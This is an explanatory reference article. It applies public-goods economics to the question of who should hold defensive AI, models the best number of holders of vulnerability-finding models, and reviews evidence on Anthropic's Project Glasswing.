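# Public-good and excludable defenses: who should hold defensive AI?

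## What separates a public-good defense from an excludable one?

Defensive AI is AI used to prevent, detect or blunt attacks and other dangers, such as a model that searches code for flaws or a system that monitors a network for intruders. Many of these tools would serve an attacker equally well, so governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should have them. Who should have a given defense may depend partly on whom it protects. Some defenses protect everyone once somebody has put them in place, while others mainly protect their owners.

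An encryption library is a package of ready-made code that other programs use to scramble data so that outsiders cannot read it. Billions of phones, servers and household devices may run the same one. Suppose the library fails to check the length of incoming messages, so that a stranger who sends a malformed message gets back part of the device's memory, including passwords. The library is open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and change its code, and its maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes go into the official version. An AI model finds the vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use), a maintainer writes a patch (a change to the code that fixes it), and the next version of the library includes the patch. Every device that installs that version becomes safer, though most of the owners will never have heard of the library or paid for the repair.

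Suppose a hospital runs AI monitoring software that learns what ordinary traffic looks like on its network. When a billing account starts copying thousands of patient records to an unfamiliar address, the software disconnects the machine and alerts a technician. This protects the hospital, but a clinic across the road without the software remains about as exposed as before, and the vendor can refuse to serve it until it pays.

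### Rivalry and excludability

Economists describe this difference with two properties. They call the first non-rivalry. Paul Samuelson described it in 1954, when he defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's use "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Patched code is non-rival because the billionth device to install it gets exactly what the first one got, unlike a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it.

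Richard Musgrave added the other property, excludability, in 1959. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from consuming it. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it, but someone who pays for a streetlight can't stop the neighbors from using its light. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) calls a good non-excludable when keeping people out is impractical or prohibitively expensive, and notes that both properties come in degrees.

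Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods. The table lists a standard example of each kind and the defenses that roughly fit it.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good (food, clothes): a respirator; the hospital's monitoring service | Club good (a film in a cinema): attack warnings that a group of banks share among themselves |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource (fish stocks): the hours that maintainers spend checking bug reports | Public good (national defense): a patch to an open-source library; published results of wastewater testing for new viruses |

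A defense is a public good (the bottom right cell) only if nobody can practically shut others out of it and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. An excludable defense can be in either cell of the top row. Common-pool resources are neither public-good nor excludable defenses.

James Buchanan introduced club goods to economics in his 1965 paper "An Economic Theory of Clubs". He thought that most goods lie somewhere between the purely private and the purely public, and he wanted to know how many people should share them. A swimming pool, for example, can belong to one family or to fifty. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost, but eventually the pool gets crowded. The best number of members is one person or household for a purely private good, and has no upper limit for a purely public one. Exclusion also makes it possible to charge. According to *Retrospectives*, an article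 on Buchanan in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, he intended clubs as an answer to Samuelson, a way to let each person pay exactly what he wants to pay for a shared good. The vendor of the hospital's software can bill its customers, while the maintainer of the encryption library has nobody in particular to bill.

All six defenses fit their cells imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from particular steam engines, which are excludable and rival. Similarly, a patch's text is available to all, but it protects only the devices on which somebody has installed it. Wastewater testing has a narrower reach than the table suggests, because it covers only the people on one city's sewers. Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the orthodox definition of a pure public good as one "equally available to all members of the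 relevant community", and for many defenses that community is a town rather than the world. The testing laboratory could also sell its results to subscribers, which would make the measurements a club good.

The banks' warnings start out non-rival, since news of a malicious address is as useful to the tenth bank as to the first. But a larger group leaks more, and an attacker who learns of a warning changes address, so the warnings can become less useful as the club grows. Maintainers' hours are like fish in that anyone can send a bug report, and each report uses up time that another one needed. But maintainers can exclude people by not reading mail from strangers. The hospital's software is hard to classify because the vendor can copy the code at almost no cost, which suggests a club good, but the computing power and the technicians who answer its alarms can serve only so many customers at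 once. Even the respirator, which seems purely private, protects bystanders if it has no exhalation valve, because it catches some of the virus that an infected wearer breathes out. This benefit is a spillover, a gain or loss that one party's defense causes to others.

A defense can also move between cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, radio broadcasts were once a public good because nobody could easily stop people from tuning in, but digital technology changed that. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. Whether a patch is a public good likewise depends on licenses and who sees it first, as well as on the nature of software, so whoever writes a fix may be able to keep it for members.

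### Four meanings of "holding" defensive AI

The question of who should hold defensive AI combines four questions: who has the model, who directs it, who receives its findings, and who is protected. In the case of the encryption library, a different party might fill each role. An AI developer has the model, meaning that its servers store the weights (the numbers that training produced). A security firm rents access over the internet and directs the model by choosing which library to search and deciding what to do with the results. The maintainer receives a report of the flaw. A phone owner gets an update overnight and is protected without doing anything.

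A "holder" is a party that can direct the system, and a "beneficiary" is anyone the defense makes safer. A party can have a copy of a model without being a holder. For example, a small country's health ministry can download an openly licensed model but lack the data, computers and specialists to get useful work out of it. Stinckwich and colleagues found this gap throughout efforts to treat AI systems as public goods. Conversely, the security firm is a holder even though it has never possessed the weights of the model it directs. The two roles can also be separate in an excludable defense. If the hospital leaves its monitoring entirely to a contractor, the contractor is the holder and the hospital is a beneficiary.

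The distinction between public-good and excludable defenses concerns the last two meanings, receiving findings and being protected, because someone may be able to withhold findings or protection. The dispute over concentration is about having the model and directing it. Who has or directs a model does not determine who benefits from it. For example, one company can keep a model to itself and use it to produce patches for the whole world, while a bank can use a model that anyone may download to search its own unpublished code and tell nobody what it found.

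The number of people who hold a defensive tool matters much more when the tool can also be used for harm. Vulnerability-finding models are dual-use, meaning the same ability serves defense and attack. A defender and an attacker would both use the model to read the code, find the missing length check and work out which message would trigger it. The defender would then report the flaw to the maintainer, while the attacker would write a program that steals passwords. Software that only watches a single network for odd behavior is much less useful to an attacker. The vulnerability-finding model is therefore more dangerous to distribute, even though its output is easier to share with the world.

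Misuse risk is the chance that a holder, or someone who steals or borrows its access, will use the AI to attack. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their cyber operations. The difficulty extends beyond software. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety measures require advanced capabilities to carry out, so the wish to share safety advances conflicts with the wish to limit the spread of dangerous abilities.

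### The dispute over concentration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants defenses that do not depend on a trusted center. His *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", argues that people should speed up technologies that favor defenders over attackers without giving more power to central authorities. He grants that central control for the sake of safety has a lasting appeal, but says "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples include the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne, and militaries, which safety regulation exempts by default. He does not propose simply giving everyone the strongest models, and he faults many enthusiasts for decentralized AI for neglecting defense. If liability rules proved too weak, he would favor a means of cutting the world's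 available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, on equal terms for all countries. The defenses he likes include public goods, such as open-source vaccine instructions, and excludable ones, such as a pocket air tester.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more afraid of the wrong government getting ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that using drones against drones, or cyberdefense against cyberattack, will work only if the defender's AI is about as powerful as the attacker's, so safety depends on a balance of power. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a leader may pull away, and he wants that leader to be the democracies. He calls this strategy "entente", a term from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) gives the fullest version of the plan, a coalition of democracies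 that share chips and chip-making equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another, partly with AI-led cyberdefenses. The coalition is a club in Buchanan's terms, though any country that meets its standards could join, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Amodei also fears concentrated power, above all a drone army with too few "fingers on the button", and wants checks on both governments and AI companies.

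The two men disagree largely about whether a center abusing or bungling its power is more likely than an autocratic rival overtaking everyone else. Neither bases his answer on whether outsiders can be excluded from a particular defense. Buterin discusses public goods, but mainly as a problem of how to pay for them.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, adapted here to software, shows how free riding can leave a flaw unfixed. Two firms rely on the same library. A fix would be worth 100 to each of them and would cost 150 to produce. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 while the other gains 100. Each firm does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the flaw remains.

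But suppose the fix is worth 200 to one of the firms. That firm will pay the whole 150 itself because it still comes out 50 ahead, even though the other firm gains 100 for free. Mancur Olson, an economist who studied collective action, called a group like this "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might contribute to AI safety out of similar self-interest, although they warn that uncoordinated moves could also feed a race. A large technology company whose products all depend on one encryption library likewise has reason to pay for repairs to it, even though its competitors also benefit.

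Public-good defenses may offer a way around the disagreement between Buterin and Amodei, because a defense that protects everyone needs only a few holders. A few capable and motivated parties could search shared code for flaws and publish the fixes. Everyone else would be safer without having a tool that can also break into computers, so protection would be wide and the risk of misuse would stay low. This argument assumes that those few parties will look for flaws that matter to other people, and that their fixes will reach the vulnerable machines.

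## How many holders does each kind of defense need?

A few parties could search shared code for everyone, but "a few" might mean two or two hundred. The right number depends on what one more searcher would find and how much harm it might do with the tool. The small model below, made up for this reference, illustrates the tradeoff with invented numbers.

### Two rules for adding holders

Suppose N parties run the same open-source code, and h of them hold an AI that finds vulnerabilities. Each holder independently finds a share p of the flaws and publishes the fixes, which everyone installs immediately. A flaw survives only if every holder misses it, which happens with probability (1 − p)^h. If a complete set of fixes is worth b to each party, each gains b(1 − (1 − p)^h), and the group gains N times that.

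Each holder also adds a misuse risk r, the expected harm to society from its having the tool. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does 10,000 units of damage gives an r of 10.

One more holder helps only with the flaws that the first h holders missed. It finds a share p of those, so society should keep adding holders as long as

N·b·p·(1 − p)^h > r

Each new holder adds less benefit than the last, because less remains to be found, but adds the same amount of risk, so eventually another holder isn't worth adding.

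An excludable defense, by contrast, benefits only its holders. For example, an AI that breaks into its owner's network to find weak points is worth c to each holder and nothing to anyone else, leaving aside attacks that spread to neighbors. With h holders, society gains h(c − r). Each holder adds the same amount, c − r, so everyone should hold the tool if c exceeds r, and no one should if c is below r.

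Now suppose 10,000 parties share the code, with b = 1, p = 0.5 and r = 10. The first holder finds half the flaws, and each later holder finds half of those left.

| Holders | Flaws found | Gain from the latest holder | Society's gain after misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 | 4,990 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1,250 | 8,720 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 156 | 9,784 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 19.5 | 9,890.5 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.8 | 9,890.2 |
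| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 0 | −90,000 |

The best number of holders is nine, because the ninth adds 19.5 in benefit and 10 in misuse risk, while the tenth adds only 9.8 in benefit for the same risk. Anything from six to twenty holders comes within about 1% of the best result. But giving the tool to everyone would be disastrous, because it adds 100,000 in misuse risk to find the last 0.2% of flaws.

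The best number of holders also grows very slowly with the number of parties protected, rising only from nine to nineteen when the parties increase from 10,000 to 10 million. The quality of the AI matters more. Three holders are enough if each finds 90% of the flaws, but it takes 44 if each finds only 10%. A better model is probably also more dangerous in the wrong hands, which is a second reason to have fewer holders as models improve.

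For the excludable defense, suppose first that the tool is worth 5 to its owner. If all 10,000 parties have it, they gain 50,000 and misuse does 100,000 in harm, so society would be better off if nobody had it. But if that harm falls evenly on everyone, each party will still want the tool, because it gains 5 and bears only 0.001 units of the 10 units of risk it creates. If they all get it, each gains 5 from its own tool and loses 10 to misuse of everyone's tools. A party that gave up its tool would lose the 5 and still bear almost all of the 10. Charging each holder 10, or making it liable for the damage, would lead it to go without the tool.

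If the tool is instead worth 20, each party gains 20 and loses 10, so self-interest and the common interest both favor giving it to everyone. The same goes for a tool of little use to attackers, such as software that only monitors a network, because its r may be close to zero.

### Holders who find the same flaws

The figure of nine depends on different holders missing different flaws. If all nine ran identical models that found the same half of the flaws, eight of them would add misuse risk without adding any fixes.

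Today's models are far from independent in which vulnerabilities they find. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 code changes that each introduced a real vulnerability into widely used software, including the Firefox browser and the OpenSSL encryption library. They showed each change to eight leading models without saying what was wrong with it, and gave credit only for a correct explanation of the flaw. The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws. Together with GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3, it found 89.8%, while three independent models with the same individual scores would have found about 98.7%. Adding the other five models raised the total only to 91.3%. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, but if their misses were independent, we would expect fewer than one such flaw. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether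 those 23 are especially hard, whether the models share blind spots from similar training data, or whether the grading was too strict.

Overlap can mean that more holders are better, or fewer, depending on its cause. Suppose that half the flaws in the invented example are easy, so that each holder finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each finds 10%. On average each holder still finds half of all flaws. Nine holders now find only 81%, because they keep finding the same easy ones. That leaves more flaws for a tenth holder to find, and the rule calls for 38 holders instead of nine. If no available model can find any of the hard flaws, the best number drops to three.

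There is some evidence that the bugs one AI model misses are hard for other models too. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and checked whether other models found the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna found in all nine runs, but only a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found. If the other models' finds had been random within each category of bug, the chance would have been 12 to 17% however often Luna had found the bug. For the typical type of bug, Luna's runs also overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A human researcher may therefore add more than another holder of a similar AI.

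Different models also tend to repair the same vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers 14 older models and 56 vulnerabilities, and only two of the vulnerabilities had a working patch from exactly one model.

A single holder can also repeat its search. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) gave models the same JavaScript code and instructions five times, using a conventional scanner made by Snyk, their employer, as the reference. When Claude reported a flaw that the scanner had also reported, it usually did so in all five runs. Findings that the scanner had not reported varied much more. Of 161 such findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some may be false alarms, but if others are real, repeating the search would help find flaws that a single run can miss.

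This weakens the argument for nine holders. If holders find different flaws only by luck, one holder can run the search nine times and create a ninth of the misuse risk. An additional holder is worth the risk only if it brings something the first one lacks, such as a different model, a better method or knowledge of particular code. Method can make a large difference. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside a program that Anthropic designed to guide it through a security review, it found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed, at about ten times the usual cost per review.

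### Private code

Much code isn't shared. A bank's payment system may run on software that only the bank can read, so nine expert holders elsewhere can't search it. The bank's gain from searching its own code is an excludable benefit, like c in the model. The bank should hold the AI if that benefit exceeds the risk.

Fixing private code can also protect many people. Imagine a company that sells scheduling software to 500 clinics and keeps the code secret. If removing all the flaws is worth 0.1 to each clinic and the company's AI finds half of them, the clinics gain 25 in total, which is more than the risk of 10. Nobody else can search the code, so this company should be a holder however many others there are, and the same would be true of each company if there were a thousand like it.

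The actual number of holders in 2026 reflects both kinds of code. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and they used it to scan their own codebases. In June it announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These included companies and nonprofits whose code others build on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), as well as organizations in power, healthcare and communications. Two hundred holders would be far too many by the nine-holder calculation if they all searched the same library, but could be too few if thousands of organizations have important code that no one else can see.

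### Misuse risk that doesn't grow evenly

The model assumes that every holder creates the same risk, r, but some holders are more careful than others. A company with good security and audited staff might create a risk of 3, and a careless one a risk of 50. Only the careful company should then have an excludable defense worth 20, so the rule that everyone or no one should hold such a defense no longer applies. Anthropic tries to sort applicants this way through its security requirements for new members of its program.

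Risk may also level off as the number of holders grows. Suppose the 10,000 units of damage can happen only once, because the first thief to copy the model passes it on to every other attacker. Each holder still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the source of the leak, but once the model has leaked, adding holders does no further damage. For the public-good defense the best number is still nine, since giving everyone the model would make a leak almost certain and wipe out nearly all of the gain. For the excludable defense worth 5, universal access is now better than none, because the parties gain 50,000 and lose about 10,000. But if only 700 have it, they gain 3,500 and the expected damage is already about 5,000. A gradual rollout would therefore run at a net loss for a long time before it paid off, and a government that stopped too early would be left with more expected damage than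 gain.

Timing also matters, because one more holder adds little danger once attackers have an equally good model of their own. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and decides when the defender and the attacker each get the developer's new model. The defender must then find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and build an attack, or to work backward from the patch once it ships. In each round, a side's chance of completing a step depends on how good its AI is.

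In this game, the defender benefits from having a better AI than the attacker, not from both sides having better AI. Giving both sides the new model at once can even leave the defender worse off, while giving it to the defender first helps. Landolt and colleagues got their probabilities from a panel of language models instead of human experts, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but releasing the model early to the defender came out best across the range of estimates. They also treat all defenders as a single player, so the game doesn't show how many defenders should get the model early.

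Their result suggests that the right number of holders changes over time. If r in the invented example falls from 10 to 1 once attackers have caught up, the best number of holders for the public-good defense rises from nine to thirteen. For the excludable defense worth 5, it rises from zero to everyone. Delaying general release therefore does little harm where a few holders can protect everyone, and much more where each party needs its own tool.

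### When everyone has to act

In the model, one holder's fix removes a flaw for everybody, but many public goods don't work like that. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good may be the smallest or the largest individual contribution, rather than the sum of them all, as economists had usually assumed. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems.

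*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) illustrates the three possibilities with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, the city's strength is the sum of all its citizens' efforts. If two champions settle the dispute in single combat, only the best knight matters. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch.

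| How efforts combine | Security example | Who does the work if nobody coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort (the sum) | Testers looking for flaws in one program | The party with the most to gain relative to its costs |
| Best shot (the maximum) | One team works out a fix that everyone can copy | The same party |
| Weakest link (the minimum) | Programmers, any of whom can introduce a flaw | Everyone, but only as much as the least motivated party is willing to do |

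The last column comes from Varian, who assumes that each party weighs its own gain from a more reliable system against its own effort. Suppose two firms depend on the same program. One wants 100 hours of testing in total and the other wants 40. The first firm does all 100 hours, and the second does none because it already has more testing than it wanted. The total is still less than what would be best for the two firms together, because the first firm ignores the second's gain when it decides to stop. The wrong firm may also be doing the work, since the one that cares most about the program isn't necessarily the one that can test it with the least effort.

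The shortfall gets worse as more people use the program. Varian finds that if all the parties are alike, adding more of them raises the amount of effort that would be best for them but not the total they volunteer, so a library with a billion users would get no more testing than it got with a thousand.

In a weakest-link defense, no one gains by doing more than the least careful party, so the parties match each other's efforts and may settle at a high level, a low one or zero. The party with the least to gain relative to its costs limits how high that level can be. When parties differ, a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant one, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows. Anderson and Moore conclude that a software company should hire more testers but fewer and better programmers.

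On the other hand, people are less tempted to free ride here, because anyone who slacks also reduces their own protection. Hirshleifer found that the supply of a public good falls short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than under the usual rule, where contributions are added up, and by more under the best-shot rule. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), people behaved much as this theory predicts.

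A weakest-link defense can be a public good and still need action by everyone. Suppose 200 offices share a network, and an intruder who gets into one can reach them all. A free patch is available to every office. If each office has a 99% chance of having installed it, the chance that all 200 have done so is 13%. Raising each office's chance to 99.9% brings the chance for all 200 up to 82%.

Installing a patch doesn't require an AI, so there can be 200 actors and only a few holders. But sometimes the necessary action is searching for flaws, which does require one. Suppose ten suppliers each write one private component of a system that 10,000 hospitals use, and a flaw in any component lets attackers in. The hospitals gain 10,000 if all ten suppliers search their code successfully, and nothing if only nine do. With r = 10, ten holders reduce that gain by 100, so all ten suppliers should have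 the AI or hire someone who does. We would get the wrong answer here if we added holders one at a time until the next one wasn't worth adding, because the first nine add nothing without the tenth.

Making suppliers liable for damage isn't always enough to get them to act, either. Varian finds that where total effort counts, it works to make the party that can prevent failures most cheaply pay a fine for the others' losses. Under the weakest-link rule, courts need to set a standard of care for everyone and hold liable those who fall below it. Each of the ten suppliers would have to meet the standard and could then rely on the other nine to do the same.

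### Holders who don't do the work

So far we have assumed that every holder searches the shared code and fixes what it finds. But holders can free ride, like the two firms that left a flaw in their shared library because neither would pay for the fix. Let k be the cost of searching the code once and repairing the flaws. One party can gain at most b from this work, and the whole group of N parties can gain at most N·b. If k is between b and N·b, no party will pay for the work alone, even though the group could gain more than k.

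With b = 1 and k = 100, a party that paid for the search alone would lose 99. If 10,000 parties split the cost, each would pay 0.01. If each of the nine holders waits for someone else to do the search, much as parents may rely on other people's children being vaccinated, nobody fixes anything. Society is then worse off than with no holders, because it still bears 90 units of misuse risk.

Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, see this problem throughout computer security. A bank that hardens its systems pays the whole cost, but others also benefit when attackers have to develop new methods or the bank shares what it has learned. Dykstra and Yurcik conclude that the government has to coordinate and fund part of the work, as it does in public health.

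The exception is Olson's "privileged" group, where one party gains enough to pay the whole cost itself. In the example, the group gains 10,000 and a search costs 100, so any party that receives more than 1% of the gain has a reason to pay for a search. An ordinary user gains only 1, but a cloud company that runs 5% of the machines using the library would gain 500 from a complete set of fixes.

Such a company would still stop too early, as Olson expected. Suppose each search costs 100 and finds half of the remaining flaws. The first search is worth 250 to the cloud company and the second 125, but the third is worth only 62.5, so the company stops after two, with 75% of the flaws fixed. For the group as a whole, six searches would be worth their cost and would find 98.4% of the flaws.

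Very large users of shared code are good candidates to hold defensive AI because they'll do some of the work for their own sake. Olson also thought that people in small groups contribute more readily because the others notice if they don't, which is another reason to have few holders. But a specialist security firm with hardly any machines of its own might find more flaws for the same money, and it would need someone to pay it.

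Whoever gives out access could also attach conditions. Olson observed that large groups usually need selective incentives, meaning rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Access to a restricted model for use on private code is a valuable reward of this kind, and a developer could offer it in return for a fixed amount of work on shared code. The order in which holders join can also matter. Varian finds that when parties act in turn, the first may do nothing so that the second has to do the job, which leaves the system no more reliable, and sometimes less reliable, than if they had acted at the same time. An agreement made before anyone gets access would remove the first party's opportunity to do this.

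Without such conditions, large users will mostly fix the code they depend on. If a library runs only on the computers of ten thousand small clinics, no user gets even 1% of the gain from fixing it. Nine well-chosen holders could make every phone and server in the world safer without ever looking at that library.

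## Did giving a vulnerability-finding model to a few firms protect anyone else?

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few organizations whose software runs almost everywhere. Seven months later, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organizations with firms that couldn't use the model. The 13 disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have, and they fixed reported flaws as fast as before. It is less clear that anyone suffered fewer attacks. The effect on outsiders depends on whether they use the 13 organizations' products, make other software or hunt for flaws themselves.

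### Who got the model

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, lists twelve partners, including Anthropic itself. Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems and browsers. Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA supply cloud computing, chips and network equipment, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. IBM joined in May. More than 40 other organizations, which the announcement doesn't name, got access at the launch.

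The partners could use the model to search for vulnerabilities in their own code and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this use. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared a wave of large AI-driven cyberattacks in 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

Chinese and Russian firms such as Huawei and Kaspersky were never eligible. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 its terms have barred companies with majority owners there, wherever they operate. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software didn't get the model either.

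These outsiders had only weaker AI models. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos on June 9 but blocked it from cybersecurity tasks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

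### Comparing the partners with Chinese firms

Comparing only the partners' disclosed flaws before and after the launch would be misleading, because disclosures might have been rising everywhere as public AI models improved. Mosk therefore measured how much more the partners' disclosures grew than those of Chinese firms, a method economists call difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing, though the groups can differ in other ways.

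The data cover 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all come from the CVE List, an international catalog that records whose product each flaw affects and often who found it. The main comparison is between the 13 named partners and 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after.

The average partner disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch and 116 a month after it. The Chinese firms' total rose 23%, from 157 a month to 193. If the partners' disclosures would also have risen 23% without access, then access roughly tripled them. Mosk's main estimate is lower, a rise of about 120%, because it gives every partner equal weight and the largest increases were at Google and Microsoft. That estimate is very uncertain because there were only 13 partners, and a test suited to such small groups gives a range of 40% to 240%.

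Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which let an attacker do more damage than the typical flaw, rose to about two and a half times their expected level. The extra disclosures weren't mainly a backlog of old reports, since the typical wait between a partner flaw getting its catalog number and becoming public fell from 75 days before the launch to 22 days after it. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a similar jump in a separate count of 21 large organizations, which disclosed about 2,500 serious flaws in July. Their highest monthly total before Anthropic announced the model was about 490.

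Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group. They are much smaller than the partners, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law also requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what anyone may tell foreigners. If the authorities had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the partners look better by comparison.

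Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese firms published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and the share that independent bodies published stayed just above 60%. Mosk also found no effect when using a pretend launch date one year earlier, so the two groups hadn't already been diverging. But public data can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every database.

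A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. In this comparison, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the data are consistent with anything from a 5% fall to a doubling. The comparison ends in May because the organizations Anthropic added in June may include some of the 26. The partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months, at 27% and then 68%, so the short period probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

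At least one of the 26, Cloudflare, also had the model from early on. Cloudflare runs servers that protect and speed up websites, and Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), described it as a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs. Treating Cloudflare as a firm without access makes the effect of access look smaller than it was. Mosk also added Russian firms to the Chinese group, but nine Russian firms contributed only ten flaws, too few to test anything.

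It's also uncertain how much of the rise came from the model. The partners received a better tool, but they also received free credits and a strong push to look for flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raises the possibility that extra spending caused the jump and that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. When Cloudflare gave other leading models the same task as Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same bugs but struggled to combine several minor bugs into one serious attack.

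Mosk tried to separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Claude Opus 4.6, a public model from February that Chinese firms also couldn't use. This lowered the estimated effect of Mythos to a 63% increase. That may be too low, since some partners were already using Mythos in March and the calculation attributes the March increase to Opus. But if money caused most of the increase, Anthropic could have achieved much of the benefit by paying for searches with a public model, without giving anyone else a more dangerous one.

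### Users of the partners' products

Most people who gain from Glasswing will never use the model. Only Microsoft can search all the code of Windows, but anyone who runs Windows, including people in China, can install the fixes. Mozilla tested the model on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Everyone who updated Firefox got all the fixes.

Users gain only if the makers fix the flaws they find. Mosk measured this with records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers and notes when a fix arrives. Before the launch, the partners typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw. They seem to have become slightly faster since, relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux software for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, still typically released a fix for a partner's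 flaw within a day of disclosure.

These measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Within about a month of the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13. So there could be a large backlog even though the flaws that do get fixed are handled as quickly as ever. Anthropic acknowledged in May that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become harder than finding them. By November, it had marked only 217 flaws as fixed in the open-source projects it searches itself, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

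Mosk also couldn't see whether anyone installed the fixes. Many companies take weeks or months to do so, Alspach reported in October in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (2026). During that time attackers can work backward from the fix to the flaw, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview itself can build working attacks from known flaws that many users haven't yet patched. More disclosures could therefore leave slow users worse off.

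So far there's no evidence that it did. Mosk used two catalogs of real attacks, one from a US government agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck, to find the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited. The table gives the fall in that share relative to each comparison group, in percentage points, with a 95% range in brackets. A negative number in a range means the share may have risen. Zero-days here are flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them.

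| Share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited | Fall relative to Chinese firms | Fall relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | 0.92 from 1.42% (0.07 to 1.77) | 0.61 from 1.64% (−0.45 to 1.67) |
| Within three months | 0.78 from 1.73% (−0.25 to 1.82) | 1.24 from 1.89% (0.25 to 2.23) |
| By the day of disclosure (zero-days) | 0.85 from 1.20% (0.14 to 1.56) | 0.87 from 1.42% (0.11 to 1.64) |

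The share of vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, and the zero-day share fell by about 70%. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The ranges are wide, and may understate the uncertainty because there were only 13 partners. Researchers also detect attacks on Chinese products much later, a median of 175 days after disclosure, so very few are recorded within one or three months.

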